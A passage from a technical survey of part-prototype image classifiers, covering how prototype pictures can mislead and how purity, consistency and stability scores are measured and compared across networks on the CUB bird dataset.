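This could happen if the bird in the training photograph was preening. The vector at the wing's position might then mostly encode the head tucked beside it. The user would see a box around a head next to a picture of a wing, and might conclude that the species has distinctive wings.

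The software's cropping of the picture can also mislead. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) shows prototypes whose heat maps highlight irrelevant background, while the crop, a rectangle drawn around the highlighted areas, includes part of the foreground object. Someone who saw only the crop would think the prototype had matched the object.

### What projection finds

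A prototype's origin can mean the training patch nearest to it, the patches that activate it most, or the training examples that shaped it. These can be different images, and each takes a different method to find.

Projection moves a prototype to the single nearest patch among the training images of its species, however close the next-nearest patches are. For example, in a one-dimensional feature space, a prototype could be at 0 before projection, with the nearest training patch, a wing, at −1.0 and three head patches at 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The wing is only 0.1 closer than the nearest head patch, but projection moves the prototype to −1.0, at least 2.1 away from every head patch.

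The picture now accurately shows the prototype's vector but is a poor guide to what the prototype represented during training. Saving the prototype's distances to its ten nearest patches before projection would show when this has happened.

In ProtoPNet, similarity always falls as distance grows, so the nearest patch among the images searched is also the strongest match. The two searches can give different results beyond that patch because projection only searches the prototype's own species. Another species might contain several patches that match the prototype better than the second-best patch from its own species.

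### Purity of the strongest matches

PIP-Net (Patch-based Intuitive Prototypes Network) describes each prototype with the image patches that activate it most, and has no projection step. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, motivate the network's design with a toy dataset in which a picture's class is "happy" if it contains a sun or a dog. An ordinary part-prototype network could learn one prototype that responds to both, because its training encourages images of the same class to share prototypes. If the prototype's single source patch showed a dog, readers could not tell from it that the prototype also responds to the sun.

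They measure how far a prototype avoids such mixtures with a score called purity:

1. Find the ten images with the highest similarity to the prototype.
2. In each image, take the 32 × 32 pixel patch where the prototype matches best.
3. For each part annotated in CUB, count how many of the ten patches contain its keypoint, and divide by ten.
4. Take the largest of these fractions.

A prototype with the eye in eight patches and the beak in five has a purity of 0.8. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues count the left and right versions of a part as one, using whichever keypoint is nearer to the patch (*Supplementary material for PIP-Net*, 2023). The network's purity is the average over all prototypes that affect a classification.

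Nauta and colleagues did this twice, once with the ten best training images and once with the ten best test images:

| Network on CUB | Purity, training images | Purity, test images |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool, ResNet | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| ProtoPShare, ResNet | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 0.92 | 0.93 |

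(ProtoPShare is a version of ProtoPNet that merges similar prototypes, and ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network.)

The two columns are almost equal, but prototypes may still mark different parts in the training and test sets. If a prototype's ten best training patches show nine heads and a leg, and its ten best test patches show nine wings and a leg, its purity is 0.9 in both columns. This happens because purity measures how often the most common part appears, regardless of which part it is. Comparing the names of the most common parts would reveal the problem, so it helps to save them along with the purity.

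Purity is stricter than the consistency score about location. Its patch has only a fifth of the area of Huang and colleagues' box, so peaks on the beak, crown and throat are less likely to count as the same part. But purity is more lenient in using only the ten strongest matches. For a prototype tied to one species, these cover about a third of that species' test images, and purity doesn't check the rest.

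PIP-Net may also benefit from its finer feature map. Nauta and colleagues changed the last layers so that ConvNeXt produces a 26 × 26 grid and ResNet-50 a 28 × 28 grid, instead of 7 × 7. A small patch can then sit closer to the keypoint. The grid cannot explain the whole result, because the ResNet version has the finer of the two grids but much lower purity.

A prototype with low purity can still be easy to understand. Nauta and colleagues mention prototypes for "anything bright blue", human skin and tree leaves, none of which corresponds to one part of a bird. Some prototypes are also so rare that they have fewer than ten good matches, so weaker patches fill the remaining places. For PartImageNet, which has part masks, Nauta and colleagues instead used every patch with a prototype score above 0.5, and average purity was 92%. A cut-off like this avoids the weaker patches, but it works only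 if a given score means the same thing for every prototype.

When several species share a prototype, its ten best images may all come from one species. *What Do You See in Common?* (2024) introduces HComP-Net, which learns prototypes for groups of related species, and measures purity on the ten best images from each species in the group. A prototype that finds the wing in one species but various parts in the others therefore has lower purity. HComP-Net scores 0.68 for purity even without the loss term it uses to discourage such prototypes.

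*Personalized Interpretability* uses another variant of purity for its computer-generated birds. It counts the distinct combinations of parts that appear in the ten patches and divides 1 by that number. A prototype with nine head patches and one wing patch scores 1/2, the same as a prototype with five of each, whereas ordinary purity gives them 0.9 and 0.5. The variant is therefore useful for finding mixtures but is a poor measure of how serious they are. The paper also describes the prototypes with the highest values as the most inconsistent, although the formula gives the highest values to the most consistent ones.

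### Which training examples shaped the network

A training photograph can influence a prototype even if it contains neither the source patch nor any of the prototype's ten strongest matches. It might have moved the prototype towards the head early in training, or changed the convolutional layers that produce every feature vector. Finding such photographs is the task of training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example affected a given output.

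Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, extend this to the pixels of the training image. They first calculate, for a training image and a test image, the direction in which the network's weights $\theta$ would have to change to alter the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on each. The score is the cosine of the angle between these two gradients:

$$S=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x^{\text{test}}),\ \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x^{\text{train}})\big),\qquad \text{map}=\nabla_{x^{\text{train}}}S$$

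A small training step that lowers the loss on the training image also lowers the loss on the test image if $S$ is positive, and raises it if $S$ is negative. The map measures how sensitive $S$ is to each pixel of the training image. Bacha and George average the map over 50 noisy copies of the training image to reduce noise.

A linear model that has to learn $y=x_1+x_2$ illustrates the principle. All training points except $(0,c)$ lie on the $x_1$ axis, so only that point contains information about $x_2$. With regularisation strength $\lambda$, the model predicts $tc^2/(c^2+\lambda)$ for the test point $(0,t)$. For $c=2$, $\lambda=1$ and $t=3$, the prediction is 2.4, and the exact calculation assigns all of it to the second coordinate of the training point $(0,c)$.

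The score is computed for a particular test image, so one training image can have many maps. Bacha and George paired a training photograph of a person and a dog with two test images. The most influential region of the training photograph was the person for the test image labelled "person" and the dog for the one labelled "dog". In ProtoPNet, by contrast, a prototype's source patch is the same for every test image.

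Another of their experiments shows that a heat map on a test image can miss a confound in the training data. They added a red square to the training photographs of sheep, but not to those of cows, and trained a network to tell the animals apart. The network often classified sheep without the square as cows. On one such photograph, Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, mainly highlighted the sheep, but on the most influential training image it highlighted the red square. The consistency and stability scores would also miss a confound that appeared only in training images.

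To check the maps numerically, Bacha and George trained a small network on 90% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For each of 50 test images, they picked the 20 most helpful images from the remaining 10%. They kept only the highest-ranked pixels of each helpful image, replaced the other pixels with the dataset's mean, and trained the network on the result for one step.

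Keeping the top 10% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%. The advantage was statistically significant up to 60% of pixels. But the network had never trained on these images, so the experiment tests whether the maps predict the effect of one more training step. Testing whether they identify what shaped the network over ten epochs is harder and would require retraining without the highlighted pixels.

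Influence functions, an older alternative, estimate how the loss on a test image would change if one training example had slightly more weight, taking into account the curvature of the loss. Bacha and George found the results less satisfactory. They attribute this to the method's known tendency to rank mislabelled or otherwise unusual examples near the top for many different test images.

Bacha and George used ordinary classifiers, so their method would need some changes to work on a prototype. Their score is based on the loss for the whole classification, which depends on all the prototypes. To study a single prototype, the loss on the test image could be replaced with that prototype's highest similarity to the image. Projection is harder to handle because it makes the prototype jump from one training patch to another, while gradients describe only small changes. A training photograph might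 have determined which patch the prototype was projected onto and still get a score near zero.

### Birds explained by pictures of cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested whether a network needs its source patches to perform well by replacing them with unrelated pictures. They used ProtoViT, a part-prototype network built on a vision transformer. Each ProtoViT prototype has up to four small pieces, and its similarity to an image is the sum of the pieces' cosine similarities, so the maximum is 4.

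They trained the network on CUB for 30 epochs. Then they ran photographs from Stanford Cars through it, found the car patch most similar to each bird prototype, and overwrote the prototype with that patch's vector. They fine-tuned the network for another ten epochs so it could adapt to its new prototypes. They also tried a simpler approach, using the car photographs instead of the bird photographs for the projection step during training. As a milder test, they repeated both procedures with 2,044 photographs of 13 bird species that are not in CUB.

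The table shows accuracy on CUB's test images, averaged over five runs:

| Transformer | CUB birds | Other birds, in training | Other birds, afterwards | Cars, in training | Cars, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.7% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 82.7% | 85.6% | 74.5% | 85.7% |

The headline accuracy of about 85% with car prototypes matches the result for CaiT-XXS-24, which lost only 1.5 points. Baniecki and Biecek also give 85% in the captions of figures that show DeiT-Small, but its average in the table is 83.6%. The replacement noticeably reduced accuracy in the smallest network, DeiT-Tiny, which lost 6.7 points.

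Some of the resulting pairs look almost reasonable. One prototype matches black wings with black car doors, and another matches a bird's belly with a headlight. When the model classified a least auklet, the most important evidence was the similarity between the bird's eye and a headlight (3.23 out of 4). Baniecki and Biecek warn that people readily find a common feature in such pairs, and do the same with ordinary bird prototypes.

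The experiment swaps the pictures and also changes the prototypes' vectors, which changes the heat maps on the test images. Baniecki and Biecek report accuracy for it in their main text, but not consistency or stability, and those scores could have gone up or down. If the headlight prototype marked the belly in 90% of test images, it would count as consistent, and only someone who looked at the source patch would notice anything wrong.

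Accuracy may stay high because the network has so many prototypes. The last layer receives 2,000 similarities for each photograph, one per prototype, and may be able to separate 200 species using almost any varied set of measurements. The result means that high accuracy cannot be used as evidence that the source patches make sense, but it does not prove that the prototypes of an ordinary network are meaningless. This replacement cannot be made in PIP-Net because it has no projection step.

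### Showing several training patches

The simplest remedy is to show more pictures. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma et al., 2023) introduced ProtoConcepts. According to *Personalized Interpretability*, this method visualises a prototype with multiple image patches because a single image makes the underlying concept hard to understand.

In the invented case of the wing patch, a user who saw nine pictures of heads beside the one of the wing would recognise the wing as the exception. Several pictures can also clarify which property matters. If they show necks of the same shape in different colours, that property is less likely to be colour.

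Showing only the strongest matches would repeat the selection problem in Chen and colleagues' figures. A better display might rank the species' training images by similarity to the prototype, then show patches from the top five and from five more spread evenly over the rest. With 30 training images, the second five could be those ranked 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The user would then see weak matches as well as strong ones.

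### Letting people correct prototypes

*Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023) reports that prototypes make problems such as stray text in an X-ray easy to identify, and that people can correct the network's reasoning by disabling unwanted prototypes. Disabling a prototype is quick, but it doesn't prevent another prototype from learning the same text if the network is trained again.

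Bontempelli and colleagues developed ProtoPDebug for ProtoPNet to prevent this. It shows a person the training images that most activate each prototype, with their heat maps. If a prototype appears to match something irrelevant, such as a branch, the person marks it. The program then cuts out the area containing 95% of the activation and adds it to a set of forbidden examples, for one species or for all. The person can also mark good prototypes, whose cut-outs go into a set of valid examples.

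The network then trains further with two additional loss terms:

$$\ell_{\text{for}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y=1}^{K}\max_{\mathbf{p}\in\mathcal{P}_y,\ \mathbf{f}\in\mathcal{F}_y}s(\mathbf{f},\mathbf{p}),\qquad \ell_{\text{rem}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y=1}^{K}\min_{\mathbf{p}\in\mathcal{P}_y,\ \mathbf{v}\in\mathcal{V}_y}s(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{p})$$

Here $K$ is the number of species, $\mathcal{P}_y$ contains the prototypes of species $y$, and $\mathcal{F}_y$ and $\mathcal{V}_y$ contain the feature vectors of its forbidden and valid cut-outs. The forgetting loss $\ell_{\text{for}}$ lowers the strongest match between a species' prototypes and its forbidden cut-outs, while the remembering loss $\ell_{\text{rem}}$ raises the weakest match with its valid ones. After training, the person inspects the new prototypes, and the process repeats until they find nothing to forbid.

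The remembering loss could make prototypes less consistent. Suppose a person approves a head cut-out and a wing cut-out as valid for the same species. The minimum in the formula covers every pair of a prototype and a valid cut-out, so the loss also rewards the head prototype for matching the wing. Taken literally, the formula pushes each prototype to respond to both parts. Pairing each valid cut-out only with the prototype it came from could avoid this.

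Bontempelli and colleagues first tested ProtoPDebug on five CUB species, adding a coloured square to the training images of three. ProtoPNet learned to rely on the squares and performed poorly on test images without them. With one forbidden example per square, ProtoPDebug matched a ProtoPNet trained on clean images. IAIA-BL, which uses masks of the relevant pixels, did not reach that performance even with masks for every training image.

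They then chose five species for which ProtoPNet relied heavily on natural backgrounds. It initially learned branches for two species and sky for another. Forbidding the branches led one prototype to a chain instead, so a second round was necessary. After the corrections, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. (The table prints this as a gain of 0.08, but it is 0.06.)

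Bontempelli and colleagues also measured how much of each prototype's activation fell on relevant pixels. Averaging the individual values in their table gives a rise from 0.72 to 0.88, although the table lists the starting average as 0.68. One prototype's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, while the scores of three of the ten fell slightly.

In one experiment, the network had to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, where annotations and differences between imaging procedures can reveal the diagnosis. The training and test images came from different collections. Four rounds of debugging raised the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement, but the classifier was still far from reliable.

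ProtoPDebug suits prototypes that match the wrong thing. If a prototype mixes two legitimate things, such as heads and wings, forbidding either would discard useful evidence. *Personalized Interpretability* instead splits such a prototype by copying it, sorting the patches into two groups, and training each copy on one group while the rest of the network stays frozen.

To find prototypes that may mix different parts, the search looks for separate groups of similar feature vectors among each prototype's patches. This saves people from inspecting hundreds of prototypes, but the search misses a mixture of heads and wings, for example, if the network gives them nearly the same vector, because they then form a single group. Finding these cases still requires people or part labels.

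### A checking procedure

CUB has keypoints for its training images as well as its test images, so one can compare a source patch with the heat maps directly. For a ProtoPNet, the check could proceed as follows:

1. For every prototype, save the source photograph and the grid position that projection selected. Confirm that the prototype still equals the feature vector there. If it does not, training continued after projection and the picture is out of date.
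2. Look at the heat map on the whole source photograph as well as the cropped rectangle.
3. Put the consistency score's 72-pixel box around the peak on the source photograph and record which parts it contains.
4. Find the part that the prototype marks most often in the species' test images, and compare it with the parts in the source box.
5. Calculate purity on training and test images, and check that the most frequent part is the same in both.
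6. Where the parts disagree, cover the wing in the source photograph, then the head, and see which lowers the similarity more. If it is the head, the prototype may be sound and its picture misplaced.
7. Correct or remove the bad prototypes, project again if the network has changed, and repeat the check.

The comparison in step 4 gives a simple agreement rate, which is meant only as an illustration:

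$$A=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\{h_j\in G_j\}$$

Here $h_j$ is the part that prototype $j$ marks most often in test images, and $G_j$ is the set of parts in its source box. CUB's keypoints are best merged into five groups first (head, body, wings, legs and tail). Otherwise, a source patch of a beak would count as a mismatch if the test boxes most often contain the throat, although a user would see a head in both. Prototypes whose test boxes usually contain no keypoint should go on a separate list, since they probably mark the background.

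Take an invented network with four prototypes and 29 test images for each:

| Prototype | Part in source patch | Most frequent part in test images | Consistent | Agrees | Source part marked in test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | head | head, 27 images | yes | yes | 27 |
| B | wing | head, 29 images | yes | no | 0 |
| C | wing | wing, 12 images | no | yes | 12 |
| D | legs | legs, 26 images | yes | yes | 26 |

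The consistency score and the agreement rate are both 75%, but only A and D pass both tests. The last column, which shows how often each prototype marks the part shown in its own picture, is closer to what a user experiences. The average is 56% of test images, and the rate for B, the most consistent of the four, is 0%.

Some agreement will occur by chance, particularly if most prototypes are on the head. Shuffling the source patches among the ten prototypes of each species and recalculating $A$ gives a baseline. If the real rate is 80% and the shuffled rate is 75%, the user can learn little from the pictures about which part each prototype marks.

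The agreement rate would expose the car prototypes, because a headlight contains no bird keypoints. It would not detect a prototype that responds to a head's colour when the user assumes it responds to the shape. It also depends on one source photograph per prototype, so a single disagreement is a reason to look at more training patches before changing the network.

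## Compare models by their published scores

Researchers have published consistency and stability scores for more than a dozen part-prototype networks on CUB. Many of these numbers come from a single set of runs in 2023. Later papers set them beside results for networks with other backbones, other numbers of prototypes and sometimes extra training information. (The backbone is the standard network that supplies the feature map, such as VGG-19 or ResNet-34.)

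### The 2023 benchmark

Huang and colleagues re-implemented five networks from their released code and scored each on five backbones pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the consistency score for every backbone and the range of stability and accuracy across backbones, all in per cent.

| Network | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
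| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 16.4 | 17.6 | 21.5 | 18.8 | 19.8–28.9 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 28.3 | 31.6 | 24.9 | 21.2 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 35.7 | 36.2 | 48.5 | 40.6 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 44.2 | 40.6 | 61.4 | 46.7 | 53.5–64.7 | 77.9–83.3 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 48.6 | 46.8 | 63.1 | 62.2 | 58.2–67.5 | 81.4–84.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6 | 62.1 | 56.5 | 68.1 | 72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5 |

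The backbone affects a model's score almost as much as the method does. ProtoPNet is twice as consistent on VGG-19 as on ResNet-34, and Deformable ProtoPNet scores higher on DenseNet-121 than TesNet does on three of the other four backbones. Huang and colleagues averaged the results for their own network over four training runs with different seeds, but they don't mention doing so for the other five networks.

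### How Huang and colleagues raised the scores

Their network adds two modules to a revised ProtoPNet. The score aggregation module changes the last layer. In ProtoPNet, a prototype also counts against other species, which causes trouble when two species share a part. The wing of a Chipping Sparrow is almost the same as that of a Field Sparrow, so training pushes a Chipping Sparrow prototype to match one wing and ignore the other. The module removes this conflict by adding up only a species' own prototypes:

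$$\text{score}_k=\sum_{j\in k}w_j\,g_j(x)$$

Here $g_j(x)$ is the highest similarity of prototype $j$ in image $x$, and the weights $w_j$ of each species are positive and sum to 1.

The shallow-deep feature alignment module tries to keep each feature vector tied to its place in the photograph. Early layers see only small areas, so their feature maps preserve the layout of the image better than late ones. The module computes the cosine similarity $t_{ij}$ between every pair of positions in an early feature map, does the same in the last one, and penalises differences larger than $\gamma=0.1$:

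$$L=\frac{1}{Z^2}\sum_{i,j}\max\big(|t_{ij}^{\text{deep}}-t_{ij}^{\text{shallow}}|-\gamma,\ 0\big)$$

$Z$ is the number of positions in the last map. If the head and the belly have a similarity of 0.2 in the early map but 0.9 in the last one, that pair adds 0.6 to the sum.

Averaged over the five backbones, score aggregation raised consistency by 11.0 points and stability by 3.5. Feature alignment then added 3.4 and 3.8 points. But on ResNet-34, the revised ProtoPNet had a consistency score of 52.9 before either module was added, compared with 15.1 for the original. So over two thirds of the total consistency gain on that backbone came from less prominent changes, including a different similarity formula, a loss that keeps the prototypes of a species apart, and shorter prototype vectors.

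### Newer networks and copied baselines

*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* starts from an ordinary trained classifier and splits each species' weight vector into three prototypes that sum exactly to it, so accuracy stays the same. Its results for earlier networks are identical to those of Huang and colleagues. It compares its method only with their revised ProtoPNet without the two modules, and calls this the fair comparison. With both modules, their network has higher consistency than the post-hoc method on all five backbones.

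The paper also overstates some of its leads over prior work. It reports leads in consistency of 5.1 points on VGG-19 and 3.8 on DenseNet-121, but in the same table TesNet trails by 2.9 and 2.1 points, and TesNet scores higher on DenseNet-161.

*PINet* (Shin, Bae and colleagues, 2026) presents a network trained to cope with noise. During training, the network also processes an empty image, keeping early features only where the real photograph produced a response. A second set of prototypes learns from the resulting rough features, and the loss pulls the ordinary prototypes towards this set. On the five backbones also used by Huang and colleagues, the older networks' scores on clean images match the 2023 figures, which suggests they were copied, although the paper does not say so. Results for other networks and for noisy images are new.

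The next table combines these papers' results on two backbones. ST-ProtoPNet uses two kinds of prototype, which differ in their distance from the boundary between classes.

| Network | ResNet-34: consistency | Stability | Accuracy | DenseNet-161: consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare | 19.0 | 70.9 | 74.7 | 29.6 | 69.4 | 76.4 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 26.1 | 45.7 | 83.5 | 45.8 | 59.1 | 86.1 |
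| Post-hoc network | 62.3 | 79.5 | 82.3 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.9 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 86.5 |
| PINet | 70.9 | 76.1 | 85.1 | 73.5 | 76.3 | 86.7 |

PINet has the highest consistency in both columns, but its lead on ResNet-34 is 0.3 points, which would be six prototypes in a network with 2,000. Shin and colleagues report the best stability of the networks they compare. They do not include the post-hoc network, which is more stable than PINet on four of the five shared backbones. (On VGG-19 it is far behind, at 56.9 against 77.9.)

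PINet has a clearer advantage when Shin and colleagues compute the consistency score on noisy photographs. On ResNet-34, the score of Huang and colleagues' network falls from 70.6 to 36.2, while PINet's falls from 70.9 to 52.1. Huang and colleagues' network can lose about half its score despite a stability score of 72.1 because a small loss can push a prototype below the threshold of 0.8. A prototype that covers the head in 25 of 29 clean images passes with 0.86. If noise moves the box off the head in three of them, the fraction falls to 0.76 and the prototype fails.

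*OPAL* gives every species five fixed prototypes and makes them compete for each position of the feature map. Its comparison on CUB is as follows:

| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |

The paper states that it reuses published scores where they exist and computes the rest, but it doesn't mark which are which. The rows for ProtoTree, ProtoPNet and ProtoPool match the ResNet-152 results from 2023. OPAL's accuracy in the accompanying ablation matches that of its ConvNeXt-Tiny version, so the rows use different backbones.

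OPAL ranks second on both scores in this table, but the table has no row for TesNet or Huang and colleagues' network. Huang and colleagues' network reached a consistency of 62.1 on ResNet-152, well above OPAL's 50.5, and 72.0 on DenseNet-161, slightly above LucidPPN.

The same paper lists accuracies in a separate table, but a method's scores in the two tables can match different networks in the 2023 benchmark. ProtoTree is listed with an accuracy of 82.2% and a stability of 23.2. In the benchmark, the ProtoTree with that stability had an accuracy of 71.2%, and the one with an accuracy of 82.2% had a stability of 18.4. ProtoPool's accuracy of 85.5% and consistency of 35.7 also match two different networks.

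### Do the scores rise with accuracy?

Huang and colleagues conclude that consistency and stability correlate positively with accuracy. They argue that a network will make mistakes if it compares a head in the test image with a stomach in the training image. On four of their five backbones, the six networks in the first table rank in the same order by consistency as by accuracy. On the fifth, VGG-19, only Deformable ProtoPNet is out of order.

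They add two pieces of evidence from ProtoPNet alone, each on three backbones. They grouped the bird species by their share of consistent prototypes and found that groups with a larger share had higher average accuracy. They also computed the consistency score after every training epoch and found that it rose during training.

Both results have simpler explanations than a causal link. A species that photographers usually photograph in the same pose may be easier to classify, and its prototypes may also match the same part more easily. Across epochs, accuracy and consistency can rise together without either causing the other, because both start low in an untrained prototype layer.

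The correlation across networks is also hard to interpret because the networks differ in many ways. When only ProtoPNet's backbone changes, the relation disappears. ProtoPNet is most consistent with VGG-19 and ResNet-152, where its accuracy is lowest (78.0% on both). The correlation over the five backbones is −0.57, but five points are too few to establish a negative relation. On PartImageNet, Huang and colleagues found that ProtoPNet was most accurate (83.4%) and least consistent (10.6) with DenseNet-161.

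Results with better pretraining provide more counter-evidence. Huang and colleagues also scored four networks built on a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of species photographs. Each cell of the table lists the results for the ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet first, then those for the ResNet-50.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 71.2 → 82.2 | 16.4 → 16.4 | 23.2 → 18.4 |
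| ProtoPool | 81.5 → 85.5 | 35.7 → 34.6 | 58.4 → 45.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 82.0 → 85.6 | 44.2 → 39.7 | 53.5 → 48.5 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 85.1 → 87.1 | 62.1 → 56.9 | 70.8 → 67.8 |

Every network became more accurate but less stable, and none became more consistent. The backbone's size and pretraining both changed, so the table cannot show which one lowered the scores. It does show that accuracy can rise by 11 points without any gain in consistency.

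Combining several trained networks has a similar effect. Huang and colleagues added up the class outputs of five ProtoTrees, which raised accuracy from 82.2% to 87.2% but consistency only from 16.4 to 16.8. This is expected, because adding outputs does not change any prototype. High accuracy therefore does not show that a model's prototypes are consistent.

The scores can also change while accuracy stays almost the same. When *OPAL* removed both the competition between prototypes and the step that keeps only each prototype's maximum, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 85.0%, but consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1. However, the reduced version averages each map instead of taking its peak, so its scores are measured at a location that no longer determines the classification.

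In Shin and colleagues' results on DenseNet-121, ST-ProtoPNet and Huang and colleagues' network both classify 85.4% of images correctly, but their consistency scores are 36.5 and 68.1. A weak classifier can even be more consistent than a good one. On DenseNet-161, PINet without the guidance that limits the empty image's features to certain places had an accuracy of only 59.6% but a consistency of 51.3. ProtoPNet had an accuracy of 80.1% and a consistency of 21.2.

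Training more strongly for consistency may slightly reduce accuracy. When Huang and colleagues raised the weight of their alignment loss from 0.3 to 0.7 on DenseNet-121, consistency rose from 67.1 to 70.5 and stability from 65.4 to 68.6, but accuracy fell from 85.4% to 84.8%. This drop goes against the overall correlation.

### What makes two published scores hard to compare

ProtoPNet's consistency ranges from 15.1 to 31.6 in the 2023 benchmark, but Meinert and colleagues report 47.08. ProtoPShare scores 9.9 in *OPAL* and between 14.5 and 29.6 in Shin and colleagues' table. Different backbones could explain part of this variation, but several other choices also matter.

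Cropping changes the size of the bird relative to the box. If a cropped bird is 200 pixels long, a 72-pixel box covers 36% of its length. In an uncropped photograph where the same bird is 100 pixels long, the box covers 72% and will usually contain more keypoints. Huang and colleagues crop the CUB photographs to the bird, as does *OPAL*, but Carmichael and colleagues do not.

The number of prototypes varies widely between models and affects how hard the task is. *Tell me why* lists 8,000 prototypes for ST-ProtoPNet on CUB, 495 for PIP-Net and 74 for its own network, ProtoFM. With three per species, the post-hoc network's prototypes can be the head, belly and wing, which are easy to tell apart. With ten, its illustrations also include the throat and tail. Still, this network scored higher with more prototypes.

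Pruning, which removes prototypes during or after training, can raise consistency without improving any heat map. ProtoPNet on ResNet-34 has about 302 consistent prototypes out of 2,000. If pruning removed 1,000 of the inconsistent ones, the consistency score would double from 15.1 to 30.2. Users may benefit from seeing fewer bad prototypes, but that is different from more reliable matching.

Scores for shared prototypes also depend on the choice of test images. *OPAL* defines consistency over the images of a prototype's assigned class, but in networks such as ProtoPShare, several classes can share a prototype, so the definition doesn't specify which images to use. This ambiguity could be one reason ProtoPShare's published scores differ.

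The box means something different in networks that, unlike ProtoPNet, do not classify by the peak. The post-hoc network averages each prototype's map over all positions. If a 7 × 7 map has a value of 5 at one position on the head and 2 at the other 48, the peak supplies only 5 of the 101 points in the sum. The box could therefore fall on the head in every photograph even though most of the prototype's contribution comes from elsewhere.

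Because LucidPPN trains with PDiscoNet's part masks, its consistency score of 71.2 partly measures how well PDiscoNet finds parts. The comparison still helps someone choose a network, but it does not show that LucidPPN's way of learning prototypes is better than one that uses only species names. It would be fairer to train the other networks with the same masks or to train LucidPPN without them.

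Both scores also depend on the dataset. On PartImageNet, ProtoPNet's stability is between 69.1 and 72.7, higher than on CUB, but its consistency is no better. PartImageNet spreads its 41 part categories over 158 classes of very different objects. Each object probably has fewer labelled parts than a CUB bird, so a box can move further before its list of parts changes.

### Scores on birds with five known parts

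On the computer-generated birds of FunnyBirds, *Tell me why* replaces the keypoints and the box with exact masks of the five parts. For each prototype, it multiplies the value of the map at every position by the prototype's contribution to the class score. The prototype covers a part if this product exceeds 0.1 anywhere inside the part's mask:

$$o_n^{u}=1\quad\text{if}\quad\max_{i\in N_u}\,r_n A_{n,i}>0.1$$

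Here $r_n$ is the contribution of prototype $n$, $A_{n,i}$ is the value of its map at position $i$, and $N_u$ is the mask of part $u$. The rest of the calculation follows Huang and colleagues, except that it runs over all classes, includes only prototypes that take part in predicting each class, and averages the results. This treats shared prototypes the same as others.

Exact masks solve the problem of a heat map that lies on the wing but misses its keypoint. However, under the new rule, the parts a prototype covers depend on how strongly it contributes, even when its map is the same. Suppose a map has a value of 0.60 on the beak and 0.04 on the tail. Multiplying by a contribution of 2 gives 1.20 and 0.08, so the prototype covers only the beak. With a contribution of 3, the tail's product rises to 0.12, and the prototype covers the tail too.

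*Tell me why* reports these results for four networks, with 1.00 as the best possible score:

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Target sensitivity | Accuracy | Prototypes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 2 |
| ProtoFM | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 6 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 20 |
| ProtoViT | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 504 |

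Target sensitivity measures whether the explanation picks out the parts known to distinguish the classes. PIP-Net has perfect consistency and stability but fails this test completely.

The four networks have almost the same stability scores in *Tell me why*. ST-ProtoPNet scores 0.99 there, but between 45.7 and 59.1 out of 100 on CUB in Shin and colleagues' tests. *Tell me why* aims for perturbations that people cannot see, so its test may be too easy to rank these networks.

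The paper attributes ProtoViT's consistency of 0.00 to prototypes that match different parts of the bird. The 0.1 threshold might also be partly responsible. If a class score of 20 were spread evenly over 504 prototypes, each would contribute about 0.04, and none could pass the threshold. Their vectors would then be all zeros, which gives a consistency of 0 and a stability of 1. PIP-Net could have the opposite problem, because it uses about two prototypes per prediction. If their contributions are large, a part would count even if only a small share of a contribution fell on it. Publishing how often a vector contains no parts, or all five, would show whether either effect occurs.

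Consistency also changed with little change in accuracy on FunnyBirds. Removing the loss that aligns ProtoFM's prototypes with its backbone's features lowered consistency from 0.65 to 0.37, while accuracy went from 95.8% to 96.0%.

For real photographs, *Tell me why* used human judgement instead. For each of ProtoFM's 77 prototypes on CUB, the study took 50 random images where the prototype played a role and counted how many fell into the most common category. The average was 86%. This figure is not comparable with a consistency score because people could use categories that CUB's keypoints lack, such as "human" for a prototype that responds to people in the photographs.

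### What to report with a score

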